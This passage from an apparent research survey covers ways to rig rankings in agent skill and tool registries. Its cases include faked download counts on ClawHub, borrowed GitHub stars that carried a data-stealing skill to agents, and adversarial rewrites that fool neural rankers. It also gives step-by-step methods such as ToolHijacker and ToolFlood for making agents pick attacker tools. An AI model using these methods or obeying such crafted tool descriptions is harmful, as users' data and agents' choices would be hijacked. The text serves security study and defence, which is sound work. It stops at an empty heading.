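Two months later the security company Silverfort got much further with a working skill for Outlook mail and calendars, described in *Hijacking trust*. A hidden addition to the skill sent the user's name and the computer's network name to the researchers. By then ClawHub limited the rate of requests and counted at most one download of a skill per hour from the same address or user. These checks were presumably new, since O'Reilly had found none. But Silverfort found another way to raise the count that bypassed them all. Within minutes the counter showed more than 20,000 downloads, and the skill ranked first in the search results in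 its category.

Silverfort then recorded about 3,900 executions in six days, in more than 50 cities and at several public companies. An execution is one run of the skill, so there were probably fewer users, perhaps far fewer. Silverfort also had no identical skill with an honest download count for comparison. Still, a skill with no downloads would have started far down the list, and thousands of runs in a week are difficult to explain without the jump to first place.

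The researchers also asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks. Such an agent searches ClawHub and sees each skill's name, short identifier, summary and score. It picked Silverfort's skill, explaining that it had the highest score. This was one demonstration, the skill did match the request, and a model's explanation of its choice isn't always the real cause. But the false downloads counted toward that score, and the agent couldn't have discounted them because it saw only a single number combining relevance and popularity.

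Silverfort reported the flaw on 16 March 2026, and ClawHub's developers fixed it in under 24 hours. Silverfort also used the report to promote its own security plugin.

The fix restored the hourly limit, which makes large download counts slow to fake but does little to prevent small ones. A single address sending one request an hour adds 24 downloads a day. It would need more than two years to reach 20,000, but only about 24 days to reach the average of 579. The first day's downloads are worth 0.26 points, half of what an average skill has. With a thousand addresses, reaching 20,000 would take less than a day. These estimates assume that the registry has no other way to detect automated requests, though it may well have some. The logarithmic score is most vulnerable at low counts, where downloads are easiest to fake and each one adds the most points.

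### Borrowed stars

GitHub, where most open-source programmers publish their code, lets users give a project a star. Stars began as bookmarks and have become a rough measure of reputation. Several registries list skills directly from GitHub projects and show the project's star count next to each skill.

The security firm AIR made an unknown skill look established by adding it to a popular collection. The Hacker News (2026) reported that AIR wrote a skill called brand-landingpage, which claimed to build web pages with Google's design tool Stitch, and submitted it to a project with 156 skills and about 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days. The skill then had the star count of the whole collection, although no one had starred the skill itself. AIR also ran an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.

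The skill directed agents to follow setup instructions on an outside page that AIR controlled. At first the page led to Google's real documentation, and every scanner AIR tried passed the skill as safe. AIR later changed the page so that agents ran a script that sent AIR their user's email address. By this count, the skill reached roughly 26,000 agents. Sequoia Capital, an investor in AIR, gives the same figure in *Partnering with Air* and attributes it to AIR's own research, *Story of Skills*.

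Some of this can be checked against public records. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) examines the evidence on GitHub, including the proposal to add the skill, the review and the file itself. A matching entry in a public registry, skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026), showed 27,500 installs and 37,600 stars. The install count is close to the 26,000 agents that AIR said had run the script. This makes AIR's claim more plausible but doesn't prove it, because the counter may include repeated and automated installs, and an install doesn't show that an agent ran the script. The Hacker News also pointed out that AIR was about to launch a marketplace of vetted skills. Nobody can say how many of the installs were due to the stars and how many to the advertisement.

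In a close equivalent on the web, a business pays or persuades a respected site, such as a newspaper, to host its pages, which then rank well because of the site's reputation. Google's spam policies have banned this since 2024 as "site reputation abuse". The skill registry in AIR's case had a simpler problem than Google's, because it displayed a project's stars on every skill in that project. Even a crude correction would help, such as showing how long a skill has been in the project or how many of the stars predate the skill.

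Criminals have more crudely imitated projects that already have a good reputation. *AgentBaiting* (2026), a report by Island, which sells a secure browser to businesses, describes a campaign called FakeGit with about 7,600 malicious GitHub projects under some 6,600 user profiles. More than 800 posed as agent skills or MCP servers. They led users to download a program that steals passwords and active logins. One project copied the name and presentation of a well-known collection of Claude skills, though it had only 63 stars compared with the original's over 67,000.

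Island doesn't report that the campaign bought or faked those 63 stars, and they may have come from people who mistook the copy for the original. The star count still matters less than the borrowed name. A fake Walmart server had only five stars, yet Google's Gemini recommended it first when Island asked for a free Walmart server, and ChatGPT called it the best place to start. Perhaps these assistants gave stars little weight, or perhaps few legitimate servers matched the request. In another test, Claude Code recommended a legitimate skill but offered the malicious one as an alternative and repeated its installation steps. In other runs, it inspected the malicious project and refused to recommend it.

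The campaign's projects also appeared more than 600 times in public registries such as LobeHub and Glama. Island couldn't tell whether the attackers had submitted them or the registries had collected them automatically. In either case, someone who finds the same server in three catalogues may take the listings as three independent recommendations, when all three copied the same seller's text. A link farm works in much the same way, with one owner running many pages whose links look like independent endorsements.

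Island counted over 14 million downloads from about 200 of the projects. The ClawHub tests are a reason to treat that figure with some caution too, since it is a count of files fetched and some of the downloads may have been automatic.

### The cost of a fake and who can spot it

Stars are also for sale. In 2023 the data company Dagster bought test batches from two sellers, one charging €0.85 a star and the other $64 for a thousand. A month later, all of the expensive stars and about three quarters of the cheap ones remained. At the lower price, 20,000 stars would cost $1,280, a small sum for a tool seller who earns a fee on every call or for a thief who wants passwords.

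| Signal | How a seller fakes it | Main cost | Who can see the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link from the seller's own pages | Generates a link farm | Getting the pages indexed | Anyone who crawls the web |
| Link from a reputable site | Pays for it or posts a comment | The fee, or finding sites that don't use nofollow | Anyone can see the link, but the payment is private |
| Download | Sends automated requests | Network addresses and time, if the registry limits repeats | The registry |
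| Bought star | Pays the owner of many accounts | Cents to about a euro each | Anyone who studies the accounts on GitHub |
| Borrowed star | Gets a skill accepted into a popular project | One acceptable skill and a few days' wait | Anyone who checks the project's history |

Links are public, so Google, its rivals, academics and newspapers can all look for link farms, and J. C. Penney lost its search position because an outsider investigated its links. Download records are kept in the registry's own logs, and outsiders see only the total, though they may notice if it jumps by thousands in a few minutes. The registry therefore has to police download counts, even though high counts make it look popular. In both ClawHub tests, the people who faked the downloads revealed the fraud themselves.

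Stars fall between the two, as GitHub shows which accounts starred a project and when. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*, Hao He and colleagues used these records to look for accounts with almost no other activity and for groups of accounts that starred the same projects at about the same time. Many of the projects they flagged were short-lived and spread malware. They also found that bought stars attracted real attention for less than two months, but that is more than enough time for a skill that was executed 3,900 times in six days.

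None of these checks would have flagged AIR's skill, because its stars were real. Only the maintainers who reviewed the proposal could have stopped the skill before it gained those stars, and they saw a harmless file. A registry can remove false downloads by cleaning up its own logs, but to deal with borrowed stars it has to stop treating a project's reputation as that of each skill inside it. Basing reputation on how a tool behaves in use would avoid both problems, but only if the seller cannot fake the use as well.

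## Attacks on rankers that learn from data

Links and download counts add outside evidence to a score that still begins with the text. For years engineers wrote the formula for that score, and a spammer who understood BM25 knew which words to add. A learned ranker is a neural network whose millions of weights come from training on queries and the pages that answer them, so it has no formula that anyone can read. Most of the rankers in these experiments build on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

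A ranker that learns from data can react to wording in ways nobody intended. Replacing a few words with synonyms may move a page by dozens of places, even though a person would find the two versions equivalent. Repeating the query's words still works, often better than subtler edits. But repetition is easy to detect, so researchers have looked for changes that a spam filter or a reader would miss.

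### Swapping words for synonyms

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PRADA*, introduced the word substitution ranking attack. The attacker wants to raise one page for one query and can see only the order of the results, without scores or weights. In a follow-up on defences, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, put the limit on editing formally. For a document *d* of *M* words, the attacker may choose any text in this set:

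S_d = all texts d′ that differ from d in at most δ × M words, each replaced by a synonym

Here δ is a fraction between 0 and 1. The description of `meteo_daily`, "Daily outlook of precipitation and temperature by place name", has nine words. With δ = 0.25, its provider could change two of them, such as "outlook" to "forecast" and "precipitation" to "rain", and no reader would object.

PRADA chooses the swaps in four steps:

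1. Train a surrogate model. The attacker sends the ranker many queries and records the top 100 results for each. A fresh copy of BERT then learns to score the first result above the other 99.
2. Find the words that matter most. The surrogate's gradient shows how strongly a small change in each word's vector would affect the page's position. The attacker keeps the top 50 word pieces in a long document, or 20 in a short passage.
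3. Work out a better vector for each. In three small steps, the attacker moves these vectors in the direction that should raise the page. The new vectors usually match no real word.
4. Swap in synonyms. For each word, the attacker picks the synonym closest to the new vector and checks the page's position in the real ranker. If the page has risen, the swap stays.

The second and third steps need a single number to improve. With *f* as the surrogate's score, PRADA uses:

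L = the sum, over every other page d′ in the results, of max(0, 1 − f(q, d) + f(q, d′))

Suppose the target page scores 2 and three rivals score 4, 2.5 and 0.5. The first two rivals add 3 and 1.5 to *L*, and the third adds nothing because it is more than a point behind. If new wording raises the target's score to 3, *L* falls from 4.5 to 2.5.

Wu and colleagues tested PRADA on MS MARCO, a public collection built from real queries to Microsoft's search engine Bing. For each of 200 queries, they attacked nine pages ranked between 11th and 100th. They compared PRADA with the old trick of overwriting part of the page with the query's words.

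| Measure | Synonym swaps | Repeated query words |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that rose | 96.7% | 93.1% |
| Passages that rose | 91.4% | 99.5% |
| Documents a spam detector flagged, from its loosest to its strictest setting | 7–19% | 81–99% |
| Documents that human judges took for unaltered | 85% | 6% |

PRADA swapped only about 4% of a document's words on average. The swaps were almost unnoticeable, since the judges took 88% of the original documents for unaltered. They did make the text slightly worse. In the paper's example, some verbs and pronouns no longer fit their sentences.

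But "rose" includes a gain of one place. The example page went from 60th to 35th, where few people would see it. The first result gets 36.4% of clicks and the tenth 2.2%, according to figures Wu and colleagues cite in the certification paper. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) ran PRADA against a newer ranker. PRADA lifted only 1.2% of passages from ranks 51–100 into the top ten, and none from the bottom of a list of 1,000. It showed that a learned ranker is sensitive to harmless-looking edits, but synonym swaps alone would have helped a spammer very little.

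### Copying the ranker

A surrogate that imitates its target more closely should give better attacks. In *Order-Disorder*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022) trained a surrogate on about 2.7 million comparisons, each a query and two passages in the order the target ranker had placed them. The surrogate and the target agreed on 77% of their top-ten results. Two copies of one model that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 75%, so the imitation was about as close as anyone could expect.

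With this surrogate, the attacker looks for six words to put at the front of an irrelevant passage. Trying every word in every position would take far too long, so an earlier method called HotFlip uses the gradient to estimate the effect of each replacement. If *e* is the vector of the current word and *g* is the gradient of the loss at that position, HotFlip picks the word whose vector *e′* gives the lowest value of:

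(e′ − e) · g

If the current word is at (1, 1) and the gradient is (−2, 1), replacing it with a word at (2, 1) should change the loss by −2, while a word at (1, 0) should change it by −1, so the first is better. One gradient calculation gives this estimate for every word in the vocabulary. The estimate is accurate only for small moves, and words can lie far apart, so the attacker tests the 50 most promising words directly before choosing one.

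Liu and colleagues tested HotFlip on the five lowest-ranked of 1,000 passages for each query, and it brought at most 0.2% of them into the top 100. Their own method adds one word at a time, scoring each candidate by the surrogate's ranking, the phrase's probability under a language model, and how well the phrase fits the passage. It brought 15% of the passages into the top 100 of one target ranker and 22% into the top 100 of another. Without the last two criteria, which favor natural text, the figures were 33% and 40%, so the paper's headline result of nearly 40% comes from a version that produces much odder text.

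One passage about the French and Indian War ranked 998th for a question about a type of eruption. The full method raised it to 65th, and dropping the fluency requirement raised it to sixth. Inserting the query itself worked better than either approach, with about 90% of passages reaching the top 100. However, a spam detector at a middling setting flagged 80% of the passages with the query inserted, compared with 14% of the subtler ones. Human judges found 10% of the passages with the query inserted normal, compared with 70% of the subtler ones.

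### One passage for many queries

These attacks work on one query at a time. In corpus poisoning, the attacker instead adds a few new passages, each optimised to rank for many queries. Bigdeli and colleagues describe work by Zhong and others, who grouped similar queries and used gradients to write a passage for each group. A few of these passages misled embedding-based retrieval, even on topics outside the original data.

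Geometry explains the grouping. If every query vector has length 1, the passage with the highest average cosine to the queries points in the direction of their sum. On the toy weather scale used earlier, three questions might be at (2, 2, 1, 0), (2, 1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 2, 0). Their sum points along (1, 1, 1, 0), which has a cosine of 0.96 with each. A single passage pointing in that direction would rank near the top for all three.

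The method fails for unrelated queries. If *n* queries have nothing in common, the best single passage has a cosine similarity of only 1/√n with each, which is 0.5 for four queries and 0.1 for a hundred. As with keyword dumping under BM25, the spammer does better to write several pages, each for a group of related queries.

The attack is harder for someone who doesn't know the model. Li and others, whose work Bigdeli and colleagues also summarise, later made the attack faster but found that passages optimised for one model often failed on another.

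### Attacks that write whole sentences

By 2026 the stronger attacks used language models to write the text. One of them, CRAFT by Bigdeli and colleagues, starts by generating training data. A language model receives a query, the top five results and the page to promote, and writes a sentence to insert in that page. The ranker scores the altered page, and the model revises the sentence up to five times. The researchers then train a second model on the sentences that worked best, and train it further to prefer successful sentences over failures. The second model then writes a sentence of about 20 tokens in one attempt, without using the ranker.

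They compared CRAFT with earlier attacks on MS MARCO passages, using the same ranker for all of them:

| Attack | Change to the text | Reached top 10 from ranks 51–100 | Reached top 10 from ranks 996–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | Synonym swaps | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| *Order-Disorder* method | Six inserted words | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| AttChain | A language model rewrites the page step by step, checking its rank | 34.5% | 12.2% |
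| CRAFT | One inserted sentence | 44.5% | 22.2% |

On two other sets of queries, CRAFT moved nearly 80% of pages into the top ten for the first set and more than half for the second. The same sentences also worked, though less often, on rankers not used in the training. Of the pages from ranks 51–100, 27.6% reached the top ten with an embedding model and 19.0% with a ranker built on a large language model.

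These sentences are keyword stuffing in good English. While producing the training data, the researchers rejected any sentence with fewer than five key terms, or close equivalents, from the query and the top results. CRAFT is also harder to classify than PRADA, because a copywriter who adds a relevant sentence to a page does much the same thing. The difference is whether the page deserves to rank for the query, and that can't be judged from the sentence alone.

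*SentAttack* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) attacked embedding retrieval with less information. The attacker sees only the top ten results for a query, but can submit each one as a new query to get up to 100 more, which is enough to train a surrogate model. The attacker then groups documents related to the target query, appends a typical document from one of the groups to the page, and replaces words in the combined text with synonyms.

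Of documents that had ranked between 101st and 200th, 55.4% reached the top ten, as did 34.9% of those from below 1,000th. In a mixed set, an attacker using the surrogate achieved 35.2%, compared with 38.8% for one who had the real model, so restricting access hardly protected the retriever. Appending another document is close to the phrase stitching of the early web, and Wei and colleagues do not require the result to look natural. In their comparison, putting the query's words into long documents beat PRADA at every level of difficulty.

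Wei and colleagues passed the successful documents to a second ranker, a cross-encoder, which undid much of the gain. Even among those that had started between 101st and 200th, only 13.5% finished in the top tenth of the new list, and on average they finished below the middle.

### Training on attacked pages

One reply is to show the ranker attacked pages during training. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, generated them for 100,000 training queries, with up to 20 synonym swaps per page. Plain adversarial training adds these pages to the normal examples. Their own version minimises a weighted sum:

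loss = λ × ranking error on clean pages + (1 − λ) × change in the ranking when attacked pages replace clean ones

With λ = 0.5, both parts count equally. In the table, quality is the average of 1/rank for the first relevant result, with zero for queries that have no relevant result in the top ten. All three rows use BERT.

| Training | Attacked pages that rose | Quality, clean pages | Quality, attacked pages |
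|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1% | 0.383 | 0.323 |
| Plain adversarial training | 55.1% | 0.374 | 0.345 |
| Weighted sum | 36.1% | 0.389 | 0.373 |

The weighted version avoids the plain method's loss of accuracy on honest pages. This is a good result, but more than a third of the attacked pages still rose in the rankings. Liu and colleagues tested only synonym swaps, the kind of attack they had trained against. A ranker that has learned to ignore synonym swaps may still rank a page higher for an added sentence, and generating attacked pages for each new kind of attack takes time.

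### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate would end this race for one class of attack. In their paper on certified robustness, Wu and colleagues call a ranker certified top-*K* robust for a query if no allowed combination of synonym swaps can move a document from below position *K* into the top *K*. They let the attacker change every word (δ = 1). Checking every combination is infeasible because a 50-word passage with five choices per word has about 10^35 versions.

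They avoid the count by changing the ranker. The new one scores many random versions of each document, with every word drawn from a pool of near-synonyms, and takes the average. If an attacker changes "outlook" to "forecast", the two words' pools overlap, so most of the random versions remain possible and the average can't move far. The largest possible gain for a document is:

o_d = 1 − (o_1 × o_2 × … × o_M)

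Here *o_i* is the smallest overlap between the pool of word *i* and the pool of any of its synonyms. Scores run from 0 to 1. The certificate holds if the score gap between the documents at positions *K* and *K* + 1 exceeds the largest *o_d* among the documents below *K*.

This is very demanding for long texts. With an overlap of 99% for every word, a ten-word text could gain at most 0.10, a passage of 58 words (the average in MS MARCO) 0.44, and a document of 1,129 words almost the full 1.00. Few neighbouring results have scores that far apart. The researchers could certify BERT on 9.5% of queries for passages and 3.0% for documents at *K* = 10, and on 14.0% and 15.5% respectively at *K* = 1.

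Averaging also lowered ranking quality on documents from 0.443 to 0.364, by the measure in the table above. The guarantee is statistical, since it rests on 1,000 random versions per document and a 95% confidence level.

Even a valid certificate allows pages to change order within the top *K* or to climb without reaching it, which is why 40% of PRADA's attacks on certified document lists still raised a page. The certificate doesn't cover inserted words, so it doesn't apply to CRAFT or the *Order-Disorder* method. It also assumes that someone edits an existing text. If a seller writes a misleading tool description from scratch, there is no honest original to base the certificate on.

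### Laboratory attacks and working spammers

Researchers tested these attacks on public test collections, against models they could run themselves. Wu and colleagues left an attack on a real search engine to future work. Liu and colleagues wrote in *Order-Disorder* that rankers like those of Google and Amazon are vulnerable, but they tested two public models. These results are evidence about a component that live engines may use, but they don't show how far an attack would move a page on Google, where the text score is one factor among hundreds.

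Web spammers also get feedback more slowly than PRADA, which checks the page's position after every swap, up to 50 times. They have to wait for the crawler to return. If the crawler came every three days, 50 checks would take five months, and rivals' pages would have changed in the meantime. CRAFT avoids most of this problem because it needs the ranker only during training, and its sentences partly carry over to other models.

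In other ways the experiments make the attacker's job harder than it is in practice. PRADA has to preserve an existing page's meaning, while a spammer owns the page and can rewrite all of it. Spammers also want cheap traffic from thousands of searches, so it makes little sense for them to spend hours of computing on one page and one query. A language model that writes a suitable sentence in a single pass suits them much better, and its output resembles the mass-produced pages that Google's policy on scaled content abuse already covers.

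These attacks would be hard to recognise on a live search engine. Four well-chosen synonyms look like ordinary editing, unlike forty repetitions of "maui golf real estate". To identify an attack, an investigator would probably need earlier versions of the page, its past rankings and some evidence of how the owner chose the words.

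## How a crafted tool gets into the retrieved list

A web page that ranks first has done most of its work, because many people click on the first result. A crafted tool that ranks first still has to win the language model's choice from the short list. Its chance of success on a request is therefore a product:

P(chosen) = P(on the short list) × P(chosen, given that it is on the short list)

Text that raises one factor can lower the other.

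### An early attack with copied requests

In *From Allies to Adversaries*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked every stage from retrieval to the tool's output. They used ToolBench, a public collection of more than 16,000 programming interfaces, and requests about YouTube, email or stocks. They built the attack tools using 40% of these requests and tested them on the rest.

An attacker who could inspect the retriever used gradient search to write a suffix for each tool description. The attack tools then reached the short list for 42–58% of the new requests with an embedding model trained on ToolBench, and for 80–92% with Contriever, a general-purpose embedding model. Training on the legitimate tools probably raised their scores, making them harder for the attack tools to outrank.

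When the attacker could not inspect the retriever, Wang and colleagues pasted the known requests into the description one after another, as web publishers once filled the keywords tag with likely search terms. With the ToolBench retriever, this got a tool onto the retrieved list for 36–73% of the requests in its description, but only 5–26% of new ones. In the same stage of the experiment, the gradient suffix got a tool onto the list for 39–56% of new requests.

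They also adapted PoisonedRAG, an older attack on systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Its tools reached the retrieved list more often than those made with their own method (57–69% against 42–58%), but the agent called them and handed over the user's query less often (11–33% against 24–51%). They conjecture that PoisonedRAG's tools scored high on similarity because they contained the users' queries, while the language model chose tools by how well they suited the job.

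### One description with two parts

Shi and colleagues dealt with the two stages separately in their 2025 attack, ToolHijacker. Their attacker does not know the tools in the library, the retriever, the language model or the value of *k*, and cannot send queries to any of them. Instead, the attacker builds a small imitation of the system from five example requests, some invented tools and surrogate models.

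The attacker picks a short tool name by hand and writes the description as R ⊕ S, a retrieval part followed by a selection part. Let *f′* be the surrogate embedding model, *E′* the surrogate language model and *q_i* one of the *m* example requests. The retrieval objective is:

choose R to maximise (1/m) × the sum, over all q_i, of Sim(f′(q_i), f′(R ⊕ S))

For the selection objective, the attacker puts the crafted tool *d_t* on a short list with a set *D_i* of four rivals:

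choose S to maximise (1/m) × the sum, over all q_i, of 1[E′(q_i, D_i ∪ {d_t}) = d_t]

The bracket equals 1 if the surrogate picks the crafted tool and 0 if it doesn't. Because the crafted tool is already on the list, S only has to get the surrogate to pick it over the other four.

The attack has two versions. The gradient-based version improves R word by word with HotFlip, the method from the previous section, and tunes S in a similar way on a small open model. The gradient-free version never computes a similarity score. To produce R, a language model reads the five example requests and writes a general description of a tool that could answer them. For S, the language model writes variants of a sentence that steers the choice towards the tool. The surrogate then picks a tool for each request, and the attack keeps the best variants until one gets the tool picked for all five. In one test this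 took 12 calls to language models.

Shi and colleagues inserted one crafted tool at a time into two libraries, one of 199 tools and one of 9,650. They tested each library on seven target tasks, with 100 phrasings per task. An OpenAI embedding model retrieved the top five tools for each request (*k* = 5). In the larger library, tools crafted with the gradient-free method reached the top five for 95.1% of requests, and those crafted with the gradient-based method did so for 97.3%. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of requests for which the agent picked the crafted tool.

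| Target model | 199 tools, gradient-free | 9,650 tools, gradient-free | 9,650 tools, gradient-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 98.0% | 93.3% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93.1% | 77.9% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.1% | 77.6% | 91.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.7% | 89.0% | 96.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.4% | 79.6% | 70.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.4% | 92.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.0% | 78.6% | 89.9% |
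| GPT-4o | 96.4% | 85.1% | 84.4% |

The 95% retrieval figure is less alarming than it looks. In the gradient-free version, R is a clear, general account of what a tool does, which any competent copywriter could write. Shi and colleagues don't report the rate for an honest new tool with an equally clear description, so we can't tell how much of the 95% comes from manipulation. The gradient-free version also never reached the short list in a test of 600 requests for six other tasks.

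ToolHijacker's advantage over older methods depends on the library. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 96% of requests in the small library, while PoisonedRAG, an older method, succeeded on 37%. In the large library, the rates were 85% and 80%.

### What each part does alone

Shi and colleagues also tested the two parts separately, on requests for images of space. The library had 199 tools, and GPT-4o chose which one to use.

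| Description | Gradient-free: on the short list | Gradient-free: chosen | Gradient-based: on the short list | Gradient-based: chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 100% | 99% | 100% | 95% |
| Retrieval part only | 100% | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| Selection part only | 65% | 63% | 99% | 16% |

When the gradient-free tool had only its retrieval part, it was on every short list, but GPT-4o picked it for only 5% of requests. A random pick from five tools would have chosen it 20% of the time. The library had four or five suitable tools for this task, so the model usually had good alternatives and chose them.

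With the gradient-free selection part alone, the tool missed the short list for 35% of requests, but when it got there GPT-4o chose it in 63 of 65 cases (97%). The retrieval part therefore helped by getting the tool onto the short list more often. It would probably matter more in a large catalogue, since 65% is a high score for text not written for retrieval, and the tool's descriptive name may have helped.

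Even without the retrieval part (R), the gradient-based selection part (S) reached the retrieved list 99% of the time, because the gradient search had added words about the task to S. But GPT-4o rarely chose the tool without R, possibly because the search had tuned S with R in front of it.

Fluency mattered at the selection stage too. When Shi and colleagues removed the optimization term that kept the gradient-based S readable, the tool still reached every short list, but its success rate fell from 95% to 5%. With the learned rankers in the previous section, by contrast, inserted words raised more passages when the attacker ignored fluency.

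Four retrievers put the complete description on the short list for every request. This is weak evidence about which retriever is safest, because the task was too easy for the attack. Even when the agent received only the best match (*k* = 1), that match was the crafted tool for 89% of requests.

### Newer models and stronger competition

All eight target models date from 2024 or earlier. Dai, Sun and Tao (2026), in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, tested ToolHijacker's descriptions on newer models, using Llama 3.3 70B as the surrogate and giving the agent ten tools. GPT-5 picked the attack tool for 81% of requests on one benchmark and 89% on another. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from 2026, picked it for 72% and 62% respectively, and the surrogate picked it for 75% and 83%.

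GPT-5 was thus at least as easy to steer as the model the attacker had practised on. But Dai and colleagues put all ten tools straight into the prompt, so their results cover only the second factor in the formula.

Najjar, Scionis and colleagues (2026), in *Surviving the Router*, tested both factors with GPT-5.4. They studied agent skills that carry a harmful script and instructions to run it. Each skill had to rank first against 2,000 genuine ones, including the right skills for the tasks. Unaltered skills ranked first for every task. When an existing attack added its harmful instructions without regard to retrieval, the skills ranked first for 11% of tasks.

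Najjar and colleagues then had a language model revise each skill for a group of related tasks, using the retriever's results as feedback. The share of tasks for which the skill ranked first rose to 32.3%, and the script ran for 22.0% of tasks. The skills still ranked first for 30.0% of tasks when the tasks were reworded, but for 13.9% of new tasks of the same kind.

These rates are far below ToolHijacker's, partly because first place is harder to reach than the top five. But ToolHijacker took first place for 89% of requests in its small library, so the difference in measures can't explain the whole gap. A skill is also harder to write when it has to do a real job, carry instructions for an attack and outrank the right skill. A seller who only wants more calls can leave out the harmful instructions, so we can infer little about ordinary tool spam from the 11%.

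### Twenty extra tokens in a skill file

Saha and colleagues attacked the search that agents use to find skills in a registry. In their set-up, the registry embeds the whole SKILL.md file, but the agent at first sees only the name and description. Text at the end of the file can therefore raise a skill's rank without changing its entry on the short list. Web publishers similarly used white text on a white background to raise a page's search rank without changing what visitors saw.

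They took 100 real skills from ClawHub, the top 20 in each of five categories, and appended a trigger of 20 tokens to each file. That is about 1% of an average file. The main attack needs similarity scores but no access to the model's weights:

1. A small language model proposes 50 possible next tokens for the trigger.
2. The attacker adds each one to the file, embeds the result and measures its cosine with the target query.
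3. The four best versions stay, and each gets 50 further proposals.
4. After 20 rounds, the attacker appends the trigger with the highest score.

This takes 50 + 19 × 200 = 3,850 embeddings per skill, which is little computation. The target queries were category words such as "email" and "travel". Longer requests would be a more realistic test, and a trigger aimed at one word might be less effective on them.

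Against OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the altered skill scored higher than its original in 86% of cases, by an average of 16.4%. This win rate counts any gain, however small, so the skill's rank among the 20 listed in its category is a better test. The last row of the table follows from arithmetic, because an average unaltered skill among 20 is in the top ten half the time.

| Model on which the attacker wrote the trigger | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
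|---|---|---|---|
| The OpenAI model, using scores | 56% | 65% | 80% |
| A larger open model, using scores | 14% | 27% | 51% |
| A smaller open model, using scores | 18% | 24% | 50% |
| The larger open model, using gradients | 23% | 28% | 60% |
| The smaller open model, using gradients | 24% | 24% | 62% |
| No trigger, average skill | 15% | 25% | 50% |

The attack nearly quadruples a skill's chance of a top-three place when the trigger is used against the model it was written for. Triggers written for the two open models, both made by the research institute BAAI, also raised a skill's OpenAI score in roughly 79–80% of cases, but transfer between models is much weaker than this figure suggests. Triggers written using scores left the skills ranked about where an average skill would be anyway, and those written using gradients did only slightly better. OpenAI triggers raised scores on the BAAI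 models less often.

The researchers then added keyword matches and downloads to the score, using the ClawHub-style formula from the section on link farms. Altered skills with an average of 579 downloads beat the baseline in 74% of cases. The researchers also tested a launch with no downloads, using the 50 newest skills on ClawHub. The altered versions won 94% of the time at first but 40% an hour later, presumably because competing skills had gained downloads by then.

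The formula helps explain why the decline is so fast. Suppose a skill's cosine with the query is 0.40 and the trigger raises it by 16.4%, or 0.066 points. If the logarithm is natural, a skill with no downloads would gain more than that from its first two downloads. A skill that already has 579 downloads would need about 740 more to gain as much. For a brand-new skill, faking two downloads is therefore easier than computing 3,850 embeddings, but for an established one the trigger may be easier.

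### Filling every place on the list

ToolHijacker and the skill triggers leave legitimate competitors on the short list. *ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) describes an attack meant to remove them. The attacker publishes many tools under different names so that attack tools fill all *k* places.

The attacker needs example requests and a surrogate embedding model, but no access to the catalogue. A tool *m* covers a request *q* if their vectors are close enough:

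Cover(q, m) = 1 if cos(q, m) ≥ 1 − δ, and 0 otherwise

With a budget of *B* tools, the objective is:

choose at most B tools to maximise the sum, over all requests q, of min(r, number of chosen tools that cover q)

The attacker sets *r* to the expected length of the short list, *k*, because if the list has five places, a sixth attack tool near the same request adds no benefit. The standard setting is δ = 0.3, which requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.70 between tool and request. In the ten kinds of request tested, the nearest legitimate tool had an average similarity between 0.46 and 0.64, so an attack tool that meets the threshold is closer to the request than the nearest legitimate tool is on average.

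First, a language model reads 20 of the 100 example requests at a time and writes ten tools that would suit them all. A thousand rounds produce 10,000 candidates. A greedy algorithm then repeatedly picks the candidate that covers the most requests still short of *r* tools.

Here is an invented example with *k* = 2 and four weather requests:

| Candidate tool | Rain tomorrow? | Umbrella on Friday? | Windy on Saturday? | Safe to sail on Sunday? |
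|---|---|---|---|---|
| General forecast | covered | covered | covered | – |
| Rain forecast | covered | covered | – | – |
| Wind and waves | – | – | covered | covered |
| Sailing conditions | – | – | – | covered |
| Umbrella reminder | – | covered | – | – |

The program picks the general forecast first because it covers three requests. It then picks the rain forecast and the wind tool, which each fill two more places, and finally the sailing tool, which fills the last one. Every request now has two attack tools near it, so the umbrella reminder would add nothing. Filling the same eight places with tools written for one request each would take eight tools instead of four. Greedy selection isn't always optimal, but a classical theorem guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total for this type of objective.

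Jawad and Brunel tested the attack on 11,759 tools from ToolBench. For each kind of request, such as checking email addresses, it needed 145 tools on average, about 1.2% of the catalogue. Attack tools filled the whole top five for 91% of new requests, and the agent picked one of them for 95–96%, depending on the model. Covering all ten kinds of request would take about 1,450 tools, or 12% of the catalogue, unless some tools served more than one kind.

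In this main test, the surrogate and the target were the same embedding model, but the attack also worked when they differed. With 30 tools, a surrogate with just 22 million parameters did slightly better than a large OpenAI model against all three target retrievers. Attack tools filled 69–87% of short lists, and the figures were lowest for a retriever trained specifically to find tools.

A stricter threshold makes each covered request safer for the attacker but costs more tools:

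| Required cosine | Tools needed | Short lists filled | Attack tool chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 282 | 94% | 96% |
| 0.70 | 149 | 86% | 92% |
| 0.60 | 71 | 64% | 78% |
| 0.50 | 37 | 30% | 56% |
| 0.40 | 16 | 14% | 34% |

A longer retrieved list takes more attack tools to fill. The attack needed 28 tools to cover one place in the list for every request, 145 to cover five and 311 to cover ten, or about 30 per place. When the attacker planned for five places and the agent used ten, attack tools filled only 52% of the places, but the agent still chose an attack tool for 80% of requests.

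### Equal budgets

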